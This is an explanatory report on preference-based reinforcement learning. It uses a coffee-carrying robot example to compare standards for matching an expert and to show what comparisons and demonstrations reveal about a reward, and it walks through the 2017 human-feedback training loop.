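# Whether preference-based reinforcement learning makes a policy behave like an expert

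## What it means for a learned policy to match an expert

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a way to train a machine when nobody can write down exactly what it should aim for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores what the machine does, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the preference-based version, a person compares pairs of behaviours and picks the better one in each. Researchers then usually fit a preference model, which predicts those picks, and train the machine to behave in ways that score highly under the model. They have used the approach on simulated robots and Atari games, and under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback it became a standard step in building chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

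The person who picks the preferred behavior is often good at the task. Whether the learned policy ends up behaving like that person depends partly on what "behaving like" means. The research literature uses at least three meanings, and even in very small problems a policy can match the expert in one sense but not in another.

### A robot, a cup and four routes

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of coffee across a building. Its *state* at any moment is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the robot is and how full the cup is. An *action* is what the robot does in that state, such as turning left into a corridor. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, one policy might turn left at the first junction nine times in ten and go straight on otherwise. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states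 and actions from the start of the trip to the end. A *segment* is part of a trajectory, such as the few seconds spent getting through a doorway.

The *expert* is the person or policy whose behaviour or judgement sets the standard. Behind the expert's judgements stands a *true reward*, which the robot never observes. For the cup it is minus 1 for every minute and minus 4 for every spill. The value of a policy is the total true reward it earns on an average trip. (Many papers also discount rewards that come later; nothing here turns on that.)

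An expert can teach the robot in two ways. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that the expert produces, such as by steering the robot across the building while it records the trip. A *comparison* is a label saying which of two trajectories the expert prefers, such as the slow dry trip over the quick wet one. The trajectories can be as short as the one- to two-second clips that judges compared in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Those judges could also call a pair equal or decline to compare it.

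Last comes the *feature map*, a function that turns a trajectory into a short list of numbers. For the cup, the list is minutes and spills, so a four-minute trip with two spills becomes (4, 2). The average of these lists over the trips a policy produces is the policy's feature expectation. The robot has four routes to choose from:

| Route | Minutes | Spills | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −5 |
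| B | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| D | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Route A is a shortcut over a bumpy floor. Routes B and D run along opposite sides of the building and take the same amount of time. The expert always takes B.

### From scores to comparisons

To learn from comparisons, one needs some assumption about how an expert's picks relate to the reward. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If trajectories 1 and 2 have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the model puts the probability that the expert prefers 1 at

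P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Put another way, the log-odds of preferring one behaviour equal the difference between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

For the cup, B beats A by 2 points of reward, so the expert prefers B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. A beats C by 1 point, which gives 0.73, and B beats C by 3 points, which gives 0.95. B and D have equal rewards, so the model predicts a probability of 0.5.

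The formula depends only on the difference in points between routes, so adding ten points to every route would leave each of these probabilities unchanged. It also allows the expert to be inconsistent. A person whose judgements follow this model picks the spilled cup over the dry one about one time in eight, and inconsistent choices are most common when the difference is small.

### Three standards of match

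The strictest standard in use, which this report calls a trajectory match, requires the policy to produce the same distribution of trajectories as the expert. If the expert always takes route B, the policy must too. If the expert takes route B on 70% of trips and route D on the rest, the policy must split its trips in the same proportion. The policy may still differ from the expert in states that neither ever reaches.

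A looser standard, called a feature match, requires the policy to have the same feature expectations as the expert. The robot must take as long and spill as much as the expert on average, but it can use any route. This standard goes back to *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), which made it the explicit target of an algorithm.

The loosest kind of match requires only that the policy have the same value as the expert under the true reward. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defines the *imitation gap* as the expert's value minus the policy's, so the values match when the gap is zero. In practice, people seldom object to a negative gap, where the policy does better than the expert.

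A policy that always chooses D makes trips that take three minutes and spill nothing, and its value is −3. It matches the expert exactly in features and value, even though it never takes the expert's route.

### Which standard implies which

A trajectory match implies the other two. If two policies produce the same trips with the same frequencies, any average over those trips is the same, whether of minutes, spills or reward. This requires only that both policies run in the same building and that features and reward depend on the trip alone.

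A policy whose trajectories are distributed much like the expert's is also close to the expert in value. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* for an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. The policy's shortfall in value is at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of trajectories. R is the width of the range in which total reward can fall, and the squared Hellinger distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with nothing in common. If the robot takes B on nine trips in ten and A on the tenth, the squared distance is about 0.10. With R equal to 3, the bound allows a shortfall of about 1.2, while the real shortfall is 0.2. A large distance does not guarantee a large shortfall. For the policy that always takes D, the squared distance is 2 and the bound is 24, but the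 real shortfall is zero.

Going from features to value needs one real assumption, that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. For the cup it is: the weights are −1 on minutes and −4 on spills. Because averages of sums are sums of averages, the value of any policy is then

value = −1 × (average minutes) − 4 × (average spills)

and two policies with equal averages have equal values. Abbeel and Ng point out that the learner doesn't need to know the weights for this to work. It can match the averages and collect the guarantee for whatever the weights happen to be.

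An approximate version also holds here. The difference in value can't exceed the length of the weight vector times the distance between the two feature expectations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. If the robot takes B on 80% of trips and A and C on 10% each, it averages 3.1 minutes and 0.1 spills, a distance of about 0.14 from the expert's (3, 0). The weight vector has length √17, about 4.1, so the value can differ by at most 0.58, and the actual difference is 0.5.

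This argument depends heavily on the assumption about the reward. If the feature map leaves out spills, a robot that takes A on 60% of trips and C on the other 40% matches the expert's average of three minutes exactly, but its value is −5.4 against the expert's −3. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features miss part of the reward, the resulting loss grows at most in proportion to the largest size of the missing part. Swamy and colleagues give a more general condition that doesn't need a weighted sum. If a collection of scoring functions includes the true reward, a policy that matches the expert's average on every function in the collection must have the expert's value. A larger collection is more likely to include the true reward, but it also gives the policy more averages to match.

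Conversely, a feature match implies a trajectory match only if the features are fine enough to tell trajectories apart. In the cup problem, adding a third feature, "went along the D side", would separate the robot from the expert. The limiting case is a feature for every combination of state and action, counting how often the policy passes through it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, work with these counts, known as the *occupancy measure*. They rely on an earlier theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, among policies whose choices depend only on the current state. With these features, a feature match and a trajectory match coincide. But Ho and Ermon also explain why an exact match is the wrong goal in a large environment. The expert's demonstrations are a finite sample in which most combinations of state and action never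 appear, and an exact match would forbid the robot from ever using those combinations, even though they are missing only for lack of data.

A policy that matches the expert's value matches its features only by luck. In the cup problem the features do match, because only B and D reach the best possible score of −3, and they have the same features. If the expert instead always took A, with a value of −5, a robot that took B on one trip in three and C on the other two would also average −5. But the robot's trips would average five minutes with no spills, while the expert's would take one minute with a spill every time. The two scores are equal only because of the penalty chosen for a spill. If that penalty were 10, the expert would score −11 and the robot would still score −5.

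*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes matching feature expectations as both necessary and sufficient for performing as well as the expert when the reward is linear in the features. Matching is sufficient, but it is necessary only for a learner that doesn't know the reward weights and must achieve the same value as the expert whatever they turn out to be. The paper also stresses that many different policies have the same feature counts, so matching them doesn't determine which policy the robot will follow. D is the smallest possible example of this.

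None of the three standards requires the expert to perform well. Foster and colleagues state that their expert is an arbitrary policy. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best available policy. A robot that perfectly matched the expert who takes A would have an imitation gap of zero but a regret of 2. The two quantities are equal only when the expert is optimal, like the one who takes B.

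### An early version of the question

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) asked whether comparisons could recover an expert's policy. It used comparisons because an expert may recognise the right behaviour without being able to demonstrate it, as with a complicated robot. The learner shows the expert two short trajectories from the same starting state, and the expert says which is better. The learner must work out a hidden "target policy" from as few of these questions as possible.

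In this model, the better of two candidate trajectories is the one more similar to what the target policy would have done from the same starting point. The similarity measure compares each candidate step by step with a trajectory from the target policy, adds up the distances between states and between actions, and averages the total over the trajectories that the target policy might produce. The more the two candidates differ in this average distance, the more reliably the expert picks the closer one.

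This is a different kind of judgement from the one in the Bradley-Terry example. Shown B and D, an expert who scores trips by minutes and spills has no preference. An expert who goes by similarity to their own route picks B nearly every time, provided the robot's position counts as part of the state. Answers of that sort could in principle steer a robot all the way to a trajectory match, and the first sort can't. (What each kind of data can and can't pin down is a large subject of its own.)

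But Wilson and colleagues aimed for a policy whose *value* is close to the expert's, and they scored their experiments that way. The four tasks were swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart, and keeping a bicycle upright. They report that the method learned the target policy in all four, based on the average reward. Average reward is good evidence that the values match, but it can't show whether the learned policy moved the way the target did, because different movements may earn the same reward on these tasks, as in the building with the cup. The expert was a program that knew the target policy and answered according to the similarity rule, so the experiments didn't test whether people judge this way. Christiano and colleagues borrowed the idea of asking about short clips, but assumed a reward instead of a target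 policy.

### Which standard a task calls for

When a trainee surgeon learns from a senior one, something close to a trajectory match seems right, at least for the standard parts of the procedure. A patient may recover well from a badly performed operation, so the outcomes of a few cases are weak evidence of technique. Summary features such as operating time and blood loss also leave out much of the technique, and the rest of the team has to be able to anticipate the next step.

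Abbeel and Ng observe that a driving system can't blindly follow an expert's trajectory on a highway, because the traffic is different every time. It should instead learn how the expert trades off features such as following distance, speed and choice of lane. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point about crossing a city quickly. Learning to turn right at one particular intersection doesn't help a car at intersections the expert never visited, but a car that has learned to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a sensible route through them.

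Taxi data show how far the standards diverge on real roads. Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They then fitted a model whose average counts match the drivers' counts. On trips held back from training, the model's likeliest route shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, and the two agreed over at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips. Predicting the fastest route gave 72% and 43%. Matching the counts therefore helped, but on about half the trips the model's likeliest route still left the driver's for a noticeable stretch. That may be acceptable for a service that recommends routes, but one that warns drivers of a blocked street ahead has to predict which street they will take.

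For a language model used as a writing assistant, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and a trajectory is the whole answer. Two excellent letters of condolence may have almost no sentences in common, and a user who just wants a good letter has no reason to care which one they get. A value match is therefore enough in this case. If the user wants the letter to sound like a particular person, the wording matters too.

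The value standard is hard to apply outside a simulator, where nobody can read off the true reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore tested in two ways. On tasks with a known reward, they hid it from the learner and used it afterwards to score the result, hoping to come close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with access to the reward. For behaviours with no known reward, such as a simulated robot's backflip, they had a person judge how well the result met the goal and published the videos.

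## What comparisons and demonstrations each reveal about the expert's goal

In the cup problem, the expert's goal depends on two numbers, the penalty a for each minute and the penalty b for each spill. The reward for a trip is −a × minutes − b × spills. The expert's penalties are a = 1 and b = 4, but the robot sees only trips and labels. Some of these narrow down a and b much faster than others, and some leave uncertainty that no amount of further data from the same building will remove.

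### Both kinds of data as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put demonstrations and comparisons into one formula. They treat whatever the expert does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the expert tends to choose options with higher reward. For a comparison, the set holds the two trajectories on the screen. For a demonstration, it holds every trajectory the expert could have produced. The probability of choosing option c is

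P(c) = exp(β × R(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × R) over all options in the set)

where β measures how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert picks at random, and as β grows the expert almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With all four routes as options and β = 1, the expert would take B and D on about 46% of trips each, A on 6% and C on 2%.

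The formula also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. A person who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so Jeon and colleagues interpret the act as a preference for the robot standing still over finishing what it was doing.

The robot can see the options in a comparison, but it has to guess which options the expert had in a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. Suppose route A had a spill, but its door was locked during the demonstration. Every open route was dry, so the expert's trip along B is no evidence about spills. A robot that believes A was available will still conclude that the expert dislikes spills.

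### What one building can show

If the expert is perfectly reliable, each choice becomes a plain inequality: the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other option in the set. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each inequality is linear in the weights. A demonstration of B gives

- B is at least as good as A: 3a ≤ a + b, so b ≥ 2a
- B is at least as good as C: 3a ≤ 6a, so a ≥ 0

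and D adds nothing, because it has the same features as B. The robot now knows that a spill costs at least as much as two minutes. It has no upper limit, and b = 1,000 fits as well as b = 4.

A noise-free ranking of all the routes gives these inequalities and one more. The expert prefers A to C, so a + b ≤ 6a, or b ≤ 5a. An expert who always takes the best route never reveals this, because they take neither A nor C. The ranking therefore narrows the possible rewards to those with 2a ≤ b ≤ 5a. Researchers call the rewards that fit the data the *feasible reward set*. They say the data identify the reward when only the true reward remains in the set, sometimes ignoring harmless differences such as a change of units.

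An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the robot sees each pair many times, it learns that the log-odds are 2 for B over A and 1 for A over C. Therefore

b − 2a = 2
5a − b = 1

Adding the two equations gives 3a = 3, so a = 1 and b = 4. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry comparisons leave less ambiguity than noise-free ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how large a difference is, while a ranking shows only its direction. Demonstrations also reveal the size of the differences here. If the expert takes the four routes 46%, 46%, 6% and 2% of the time, the ratios between those frequencies give the same two equations.

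Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose a judge compares A, B and C, each pair equally often, and gets one comparison in eight wrong, however large the gap. The log-odds of preferring B to A then equal those of preferring A to C, so a Bradley-Terry fit sets b − 2a equal to 5a − b, which gives b = 3.5a. The fit gives the same result for any true cost between 2a and 5a.

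### The same labels in a second building

Suppose the robot moves to a building with two routes, one that takes 1 minute with one spill and another that takes 4.5 minutes with none. The expert's penalties total 5 for the first route and 4.5 for the second, so the dry route is better. A robot that learned a = 1 and b = 3 agrees with every noise-free label from the first building, but its totals are 4 and 4.5, so it takes the first route and spills the coffee. Any estimate with b below 3.5a leads to the same mistake. Ranking the original routes again won't correct the estimate, because b = 3 already gets every pair right.

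The robot can face this problem in the first building too. Suppose a corridor there has an unreliable lift, so half the trips through it turn out like B and half like C. On average they take 4.5 minutes with no spills, so choosing between A and the lift is the same problem as in the second building. A ranking of single trips doesn't determine whether A is better than an even chance of B or C. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues name noise-free comparisons as an exception to their finding that unlimited data of most kinds is enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment it came from.

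One remedy is to ask the expert about the gamble itself. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between lotteries over trajectories would determine the reward except for its units and some harmless changes. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) similarly adds comparisons between whole policies to the usual list of feedback. For example, we could ask the expert whether they would rather take A every day or the lift every day, and their answer would show that b is at least 3.5a.

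### Five queries or unlimited queries

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how fast each kind of data shrinks the feasible set by computing the share of all weight vectors of length at most 1 that still fit the data. By this measure, one comparison of B with A leaves 50% of the possible cost pairs (a, b), one demonstration of B leaves 7.4%, and the complete ranking leaves 4.2%.

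The results were similar in a small grid world that also had two features. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region and comparisons the next smallest. One demonstration contrasts the expert's action with the alternatives at every state it visits, while a comparison gives a single inequality. With unlimited noise-free data, comparisons left the smallest region instead.

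The reversal depends on very large amounts of data. When the researchers varied the budget from 1 to 20 queries, with 100 random sets of queries at each size, demonstrations had the smallest region at every size. Comparisons came close only from about 15 queries on and never overtook demonstrations in this range, although Larian and colleagues describe a crossover. Jeon and colleagues had found a compatible pattern by computing which kind of query should be most informative at each stage. In the environments they tried, demonstrations were best while little was known about the reward, and comparisons were best later for fine-tuning it.

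With unlimited data, the case for comparisons depends on a proposition by Larian and colleagues about two regions of possible rewards. The first is defined by all the inequalities that demonstrations can supply, each placing an optimal trajectory at or above another trajectory from the same starting state. The second is defined by all pairs of trajectories that the true reward ranks strictly. Larian and colleagues argue that comparisons could supply every inequality that demonstrations can, so the comparison region lies inside the demonstration region. Comparisons also rank pairs of suboptimal trajectories, which demonstrations do not rank, so the proposition states that the comparison region is strictly smaller.

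That strict inequality can fail, for example in a building with only routes A and B. A demonstration of B and a comparison of B with A both give b ≥ 2a. There is no pair of suboptimal routes to rank, so the two regions are identical. An appendix to the paper rules out such cases with the assumption that at least one comparison adds something the demonstrations don't imply. The four-route building meets that assumption because it allows a comparison of A with C.

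Ties cause a different problem. Suppose the only routes are A and a dry one that takes five minutes, and the expert's penalty is 5 for each. If the expert demonstrates both, we can infer that a + b = 5a, so b = 4a. Strict comparisons reveal nothing, because the expert has no strict preference. Demonstrations are therefore more informative here, even with unlimited data, unless the judge is allowed to call a pair equal.

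The size of the feasible set also does not show where the uncertainty lies. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) mapped this uncertainty in a 10-by-10 grid world with simulated feedback. Two demonstrations gave confident estimates of the reward along the expert's path but left it undetermined over large areas. The 256 comparisons covered more of the grid, but the resulting estimate could also assign high reward to squares that good trajectories often pass through on the way to the goal. Such an estimate may reward a policy for lingering there.

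### Features that one environment never tests

In the second building, the robot failed because noise-free labels give only inequalities. Exact Bradley-Terry odds from the first building would have prevented the mistake. Larian and colleagues prove that even perfect data from one environment can't remove another kind of ambiguity.

If the first building had only the dry routes B, C and D, its trips would differ in minutes but never in spills, so no demonstration or comparison would depend on b. The exact odds of B against C would give the penalty for a minute, but b could still be 4, zero or negative, and a negative b would make spilling attractive. The general proof similarly uses a direction in feature space along which no two trajectories in the first environment differ. Changing the true weights in that direction alters no label in that environment. If trajectories in a second environment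 do differ along it, a large enough change reverses one of the second environment's labels.

More queries in the same building are therefore useless, and the expert has to give feedback somewhere else. Larian and colleagues tested how much the choice of place matters in two families of 50 grid layouts each, with 10 layouts in each family held out. One family was a plain grid world, and in the other, LavaMiniGrid, the agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava. Their algorithm first picks the layouts that expose the most new inequalities, then picks queries within them. The rewards learned this way had zero regret on the held-out layouts in the plain grid world for all four kinds of feedback, and close to zero in LavaMiniGrid. Spreading queries uniformly over the layouts, with the same total budget, left substantially more regret in the grid world and some regret throughout LavaMiniGrid.

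The uniform method failed despite having more variety. With demonstrations in LavaMiniGrid, it used 7.1 layouts on average, while the selective method used 5.5. In the same domain, uniformly chosen comparisons did worse than emergency stops, because two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava, while people stop a robot just as it is about to touch it. However, the selecting algorithm acts as a teacher with access to the true reward and gives noise-free answers. The results show what well-chosen feedback could convey, but a learner without that access can't choose its questions the same way.

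Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the all-knowing teacher. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward under which the expert's demonstrations are best or close to it. Their learner estimates the reward from the demonstrations so far and then asks for the next one in the environment where it expects to learn most. After 100 demonstrations spread over ten training environments of mixed similarity, they measured the worst shortfall in value across 1,000 new ones:

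| Method | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|
| Reward learned from actively chosen environments | 0.126 |
| Reward learned by taking the environments in turn | 0.196 |
| Copying the expert's actions from one environment | 0.200 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 0.244 |

In this test, a reward learned in a single environment carried over to new situations worse than copied actions did, although people often recommend learning a reward because it is supposed to carry over better. Learning a reward did better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Villin and colleagues also prove that when a new environment depends on parts of the reward that no training environment tests, some error remains however many demonstrations the learner collects.

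In a set of random mazes, the active learner often chose ones in which walls cut off every goal. These mazes are useful because an expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same.

Even when two environments differ enough in theory to reveal an expert's reward, they can be too similar to reveal it in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes a two-state world where the expert earns 1 for each step in state 1. In the first version, actions have no effect on where the agent goes next. In the second, one action has a slight effect. A reward with the opposite sign, which penalises state 1, explains both experts almost perfectly. But in a third version, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, a policy trained on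 this reversed reward tends to leave. An earlier theorem guarantees that the first two versions are enough to recover the reward, but only if the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, a learner could easily mistake the slight effect for chance.

Random outcomes give comparisons an advantage over demonstrations in transfer. Suppose the robot spills on half its crossings of a bumpy floor, and the expert's reward gives a penalty of 4 for each spill. The average penalty is then 2 per crossing. A reward that penalized each *dry* crossing by 4 and spills by nothing would have the same average, so the expert would behave identically under both, and no number of demonstrations could distinguish them. If someone smooths the floor so that only one crossing in ten spills, the average penalty falls to 0.4 under the true reward and rises to 3.6 under the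 other. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the effects of actions change, provided the reward can score each outcome separately. Asking the expert to compare one spilled crossing with one dry one would show which of the two rewards is correct.

### Experts who don't perform at their best

So far the demonstrator has always taken a best route, or deviated from it in a way the robot could model. Suppose instead that the demonstrator always takes route A, perhaps out of habit. If the robot treats these trips as optimal, it infers that a + b ≤ 3a, so b ≤ 2a. But b is actually greater than 2a, so the robot will wrongly learn to spill coffee to save time.

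The same person may still give good comparisons. They may well pick B when shown videos of A and B. A comparison depends on the expert's judgement, not their skill at the controls, and it doesn't require either trajectory to be good. Comparisons also go wrong if the expert is careless or has the wrong priorities.

A robot can learn from poor demonstrations if it knows roughly how poor they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces "this trip is best" with "this trip is at most ε worse than the best", and keeps only the rewards that satisfy this for every demonstrator. In the cup example, a minute has a penalty of 1, which sets the units. Someone who takes A does 2 points worse than the best, so with ε = 2 the trip implies 1 + b ≤ 3 + 2, or b ≤ 4. Someone who takes C does 3 points worse than the best, so with ε = 3 every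 route, including A, must have a penalty of at least 3, which gives b ≥ 2. Together the two trips put b between 2 and 4, and every reward in that range makes B a best route, even though neither person took it.

Bad trips can add information even when good ones are available. A demonstration of B alone sets no upper limit on b, but the trip along A sets one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows more generally that adding suboptimal experts to an optimal one can considerably shrink the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations.

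Kim and colleagues tested their method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one. Going from one demonstrator to 20 cut the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits a single reward to all the demonstrations at once, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gave reward to the common long route. The new method's weak point is its reliance on ε, the assumed limit on how far a demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. If the robot assumes that the person on route A is at most 1 point short, it wrongly concludes that b ≤ 3. If it assumes 10, it learns very little. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning ε when nobody knows it, but their guarantees apply to correct bounds.

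Baur and colleagues tested how much a learner's performance suffers when it misjudges each kind of feedback. They combined demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, then corrupted one kind at a time without updating the learner's assumptions. The final policy kept at least 90% of its usual performance when comparisons were noisier than the learner expected, but only 38% to 50% when demonstrations were, in the two grid worlds they report in most detail. A plausible reason is that each demonstration rules out many possible rewards at once, which helps only if the learner's assumptions about demonstrations are right. The feedback came from simulated experts, and real people may err in other ways.

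Experts sometimes take a detour on purpose to teach something, and a robot that treats every trip as an attempt at efficiency can interpret the detour as a mistake. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a square worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points. Some participants simply did the task, while others had to show someone else how to do it. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the paths of those who were showing, which signalled more clearly which colours were safe.

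### When an unidentified reward is good enough

A robot rarely needs the exact reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learning an optimal policy requires only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. In the first building, any positive a with b above 2a works. The robot could count one spill as equal to 1,000 minutes and still deliver the coffee as well as the expert.

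The condition is that every reward that fits the data must lead to a policy that is also optimal under the true reward, in the environment where the robot will work. This fails more easily than it seems to, because a reward of zero for everything satisfies all the inequalities from a demonstration but makes all four routes equally good. Learning methods therefore need an extra rule to exclude such rewards. Kim and colleagues, for example, choose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a known bad policy by the largest margin.

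Even when the rewards that fit favor different policies, the loss may still be small. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy whose worst loss over all those rewards is as low as possible. In the second building, a is fixed at 1 and b is known to lie between 2 and 5. Always taking the dry route loses 1.5 points if b is 2, and always taking the wet one loses 1.5 if b is 5. Tossing a coin each day keeps the average loss to at most 0.75 for any b in that range. If 0.75 is too much, the robot needs to ask another question before it sets off. In the first building, the same ranking guarantees a loss of zero because B is a best route for every b in the range.

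An optimal policy may still differ from the expert's. No choice of a and b will reproduce the expert's habit of taking B instead of D. The demonstrations show which side of the building the expert uses, but the robot loses this information when it reduces them to a penalty per minute and a penalty per spill.

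## Learning a policy from comparisons, step by step

The cup problem has four routes and two unknown penalties, so a few inequalities are enough to solve it by hand. A simulated walking robot can pass through millions of states, and nobody has listed which features of them matter. Researchers therefore let a neural network estimate the reward, and they collect labels while the policy is still learning. Most follow some version of the procedure that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017:

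1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Cut short segments from the recordings and choose pairs of them.
3. Ask a person which segment in each pair is better.
4. Adjust the learned reward until it predicts the labels collected so far.
5. Train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn as much of the learned reward as it can.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

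In their system these steps ran side by side, so the policy kept training while people were still labelling.

The learned reward gives a number for each step, and a segment's score is the sum of those numbers. Step 4 puts the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(sum over all pairs of μ₁ × log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ × log P(2 over 1))

If the person picked segment 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they judged the segments equal, both are one half. The loss is low when the learned reward gives a high probability to the choices people made.

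### One label, one gradient step

Suppose the robot first guesses that each minute and each spill lowers the score by 1 point, so a = 1 and b = 1. Route A (one minute, one spill) then scores −2 and route B (three minutes, no spills) scores −3. The predicted probability that the expert prefers B is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 0.27. The expert picks B, so the loss for this pair is −log(0.27) = 1.31.

B's score minus A's is b − 2a. Widening that gap lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 per point. Raising b by 1 widens the gap by 1, and raising a by 1 narrows it by 2, so the slope of the loss is −0.73 for b and +1.46 for a. With a step size of 0.1, each penalty moves a little way down its slope:

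b = 1 + 0.073 = 1.07
a = 1 − 0.146 = 0.85

The predicted probability of B rises to 0.35 and the loss falls to 1.06.

The step moved b towards its true value of 4, but it moved a away from its true value of 1. A single comparison of A and B can't show whether a spill matters a lot or a minute matters little. A label that prefers B to C would push a back up, because the reward gap between B and C is 3a. The learned reward still ranks A above B, so a policy trained at this point would take the shortcut and spill the coffee.

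Christiano and colleagues changed this basic fit in several ways. They trained three networks on random resamples of the labels and averaged their outputs. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95, however large the gap. Without that cap, one wrong click on an obvious pair could produce a very large loss and distort the whole fit.

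### How close the 2017 policies came

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games with hidden true rewards. Contractors did most of the labelling, working from a one- or two-sentence description of each task and taking three to five seconds per pair. For comparison, the researchers also used synthetic labels, which always favoured the segment with more true reward, and ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

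On the robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, although results varied more between runs. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from, because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged "ant", where human labels did better, apparently because people had been told to prefer an upright robot.

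On the Atari games BeamRider and Pong, policies trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to policies trained on the true reward. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a lot but did not match them. With 5,500 human labels, the Q*bert policy didn't get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the policy trained with human labels beat the one trained on the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, while the policy trained on the true reward rarely passed one by chance.

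These comparisons measure only value. The benchmark is one learning algorithm trained with the true reward, and its performance may be well below an expert's. The results with human labels also come from a single run per task.

The loop has to keep collecting labels throughout training. When the researchers in one experiment collected them all at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

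### Total reward or good decisions

The Bradley-Terry fit assumes that people prefer the segment with more reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the *partial return* and argue that people judge something else: how far each segment departs from the best possible decisions. They measure this with a segment's regret. Write logistic(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The two models of preference are

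partial return: P(1 over 2) = logistic(reward in 1 − reward in 2)

regret: P(1 over 2) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment is

V(start) − (reward in the segment + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still earn from that state onwards.

Suppose the robot is four minutes from its destination on a dry floor. In one clip it walks two minutes towards the destination, and in another it walks two minutes the wrong way. Each clip contains −2 points of reward, so the partial-return model predicts that the expert prefers either clip with probability 0.5. The first clip has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the second has −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4, so the regret model predicts that the expert prefers the first with probability 0.98. Knox and colleagues also give an example in which the two models predict opposite preferences. In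 one clip, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The second clip has less regret even though the first has more reward so far.

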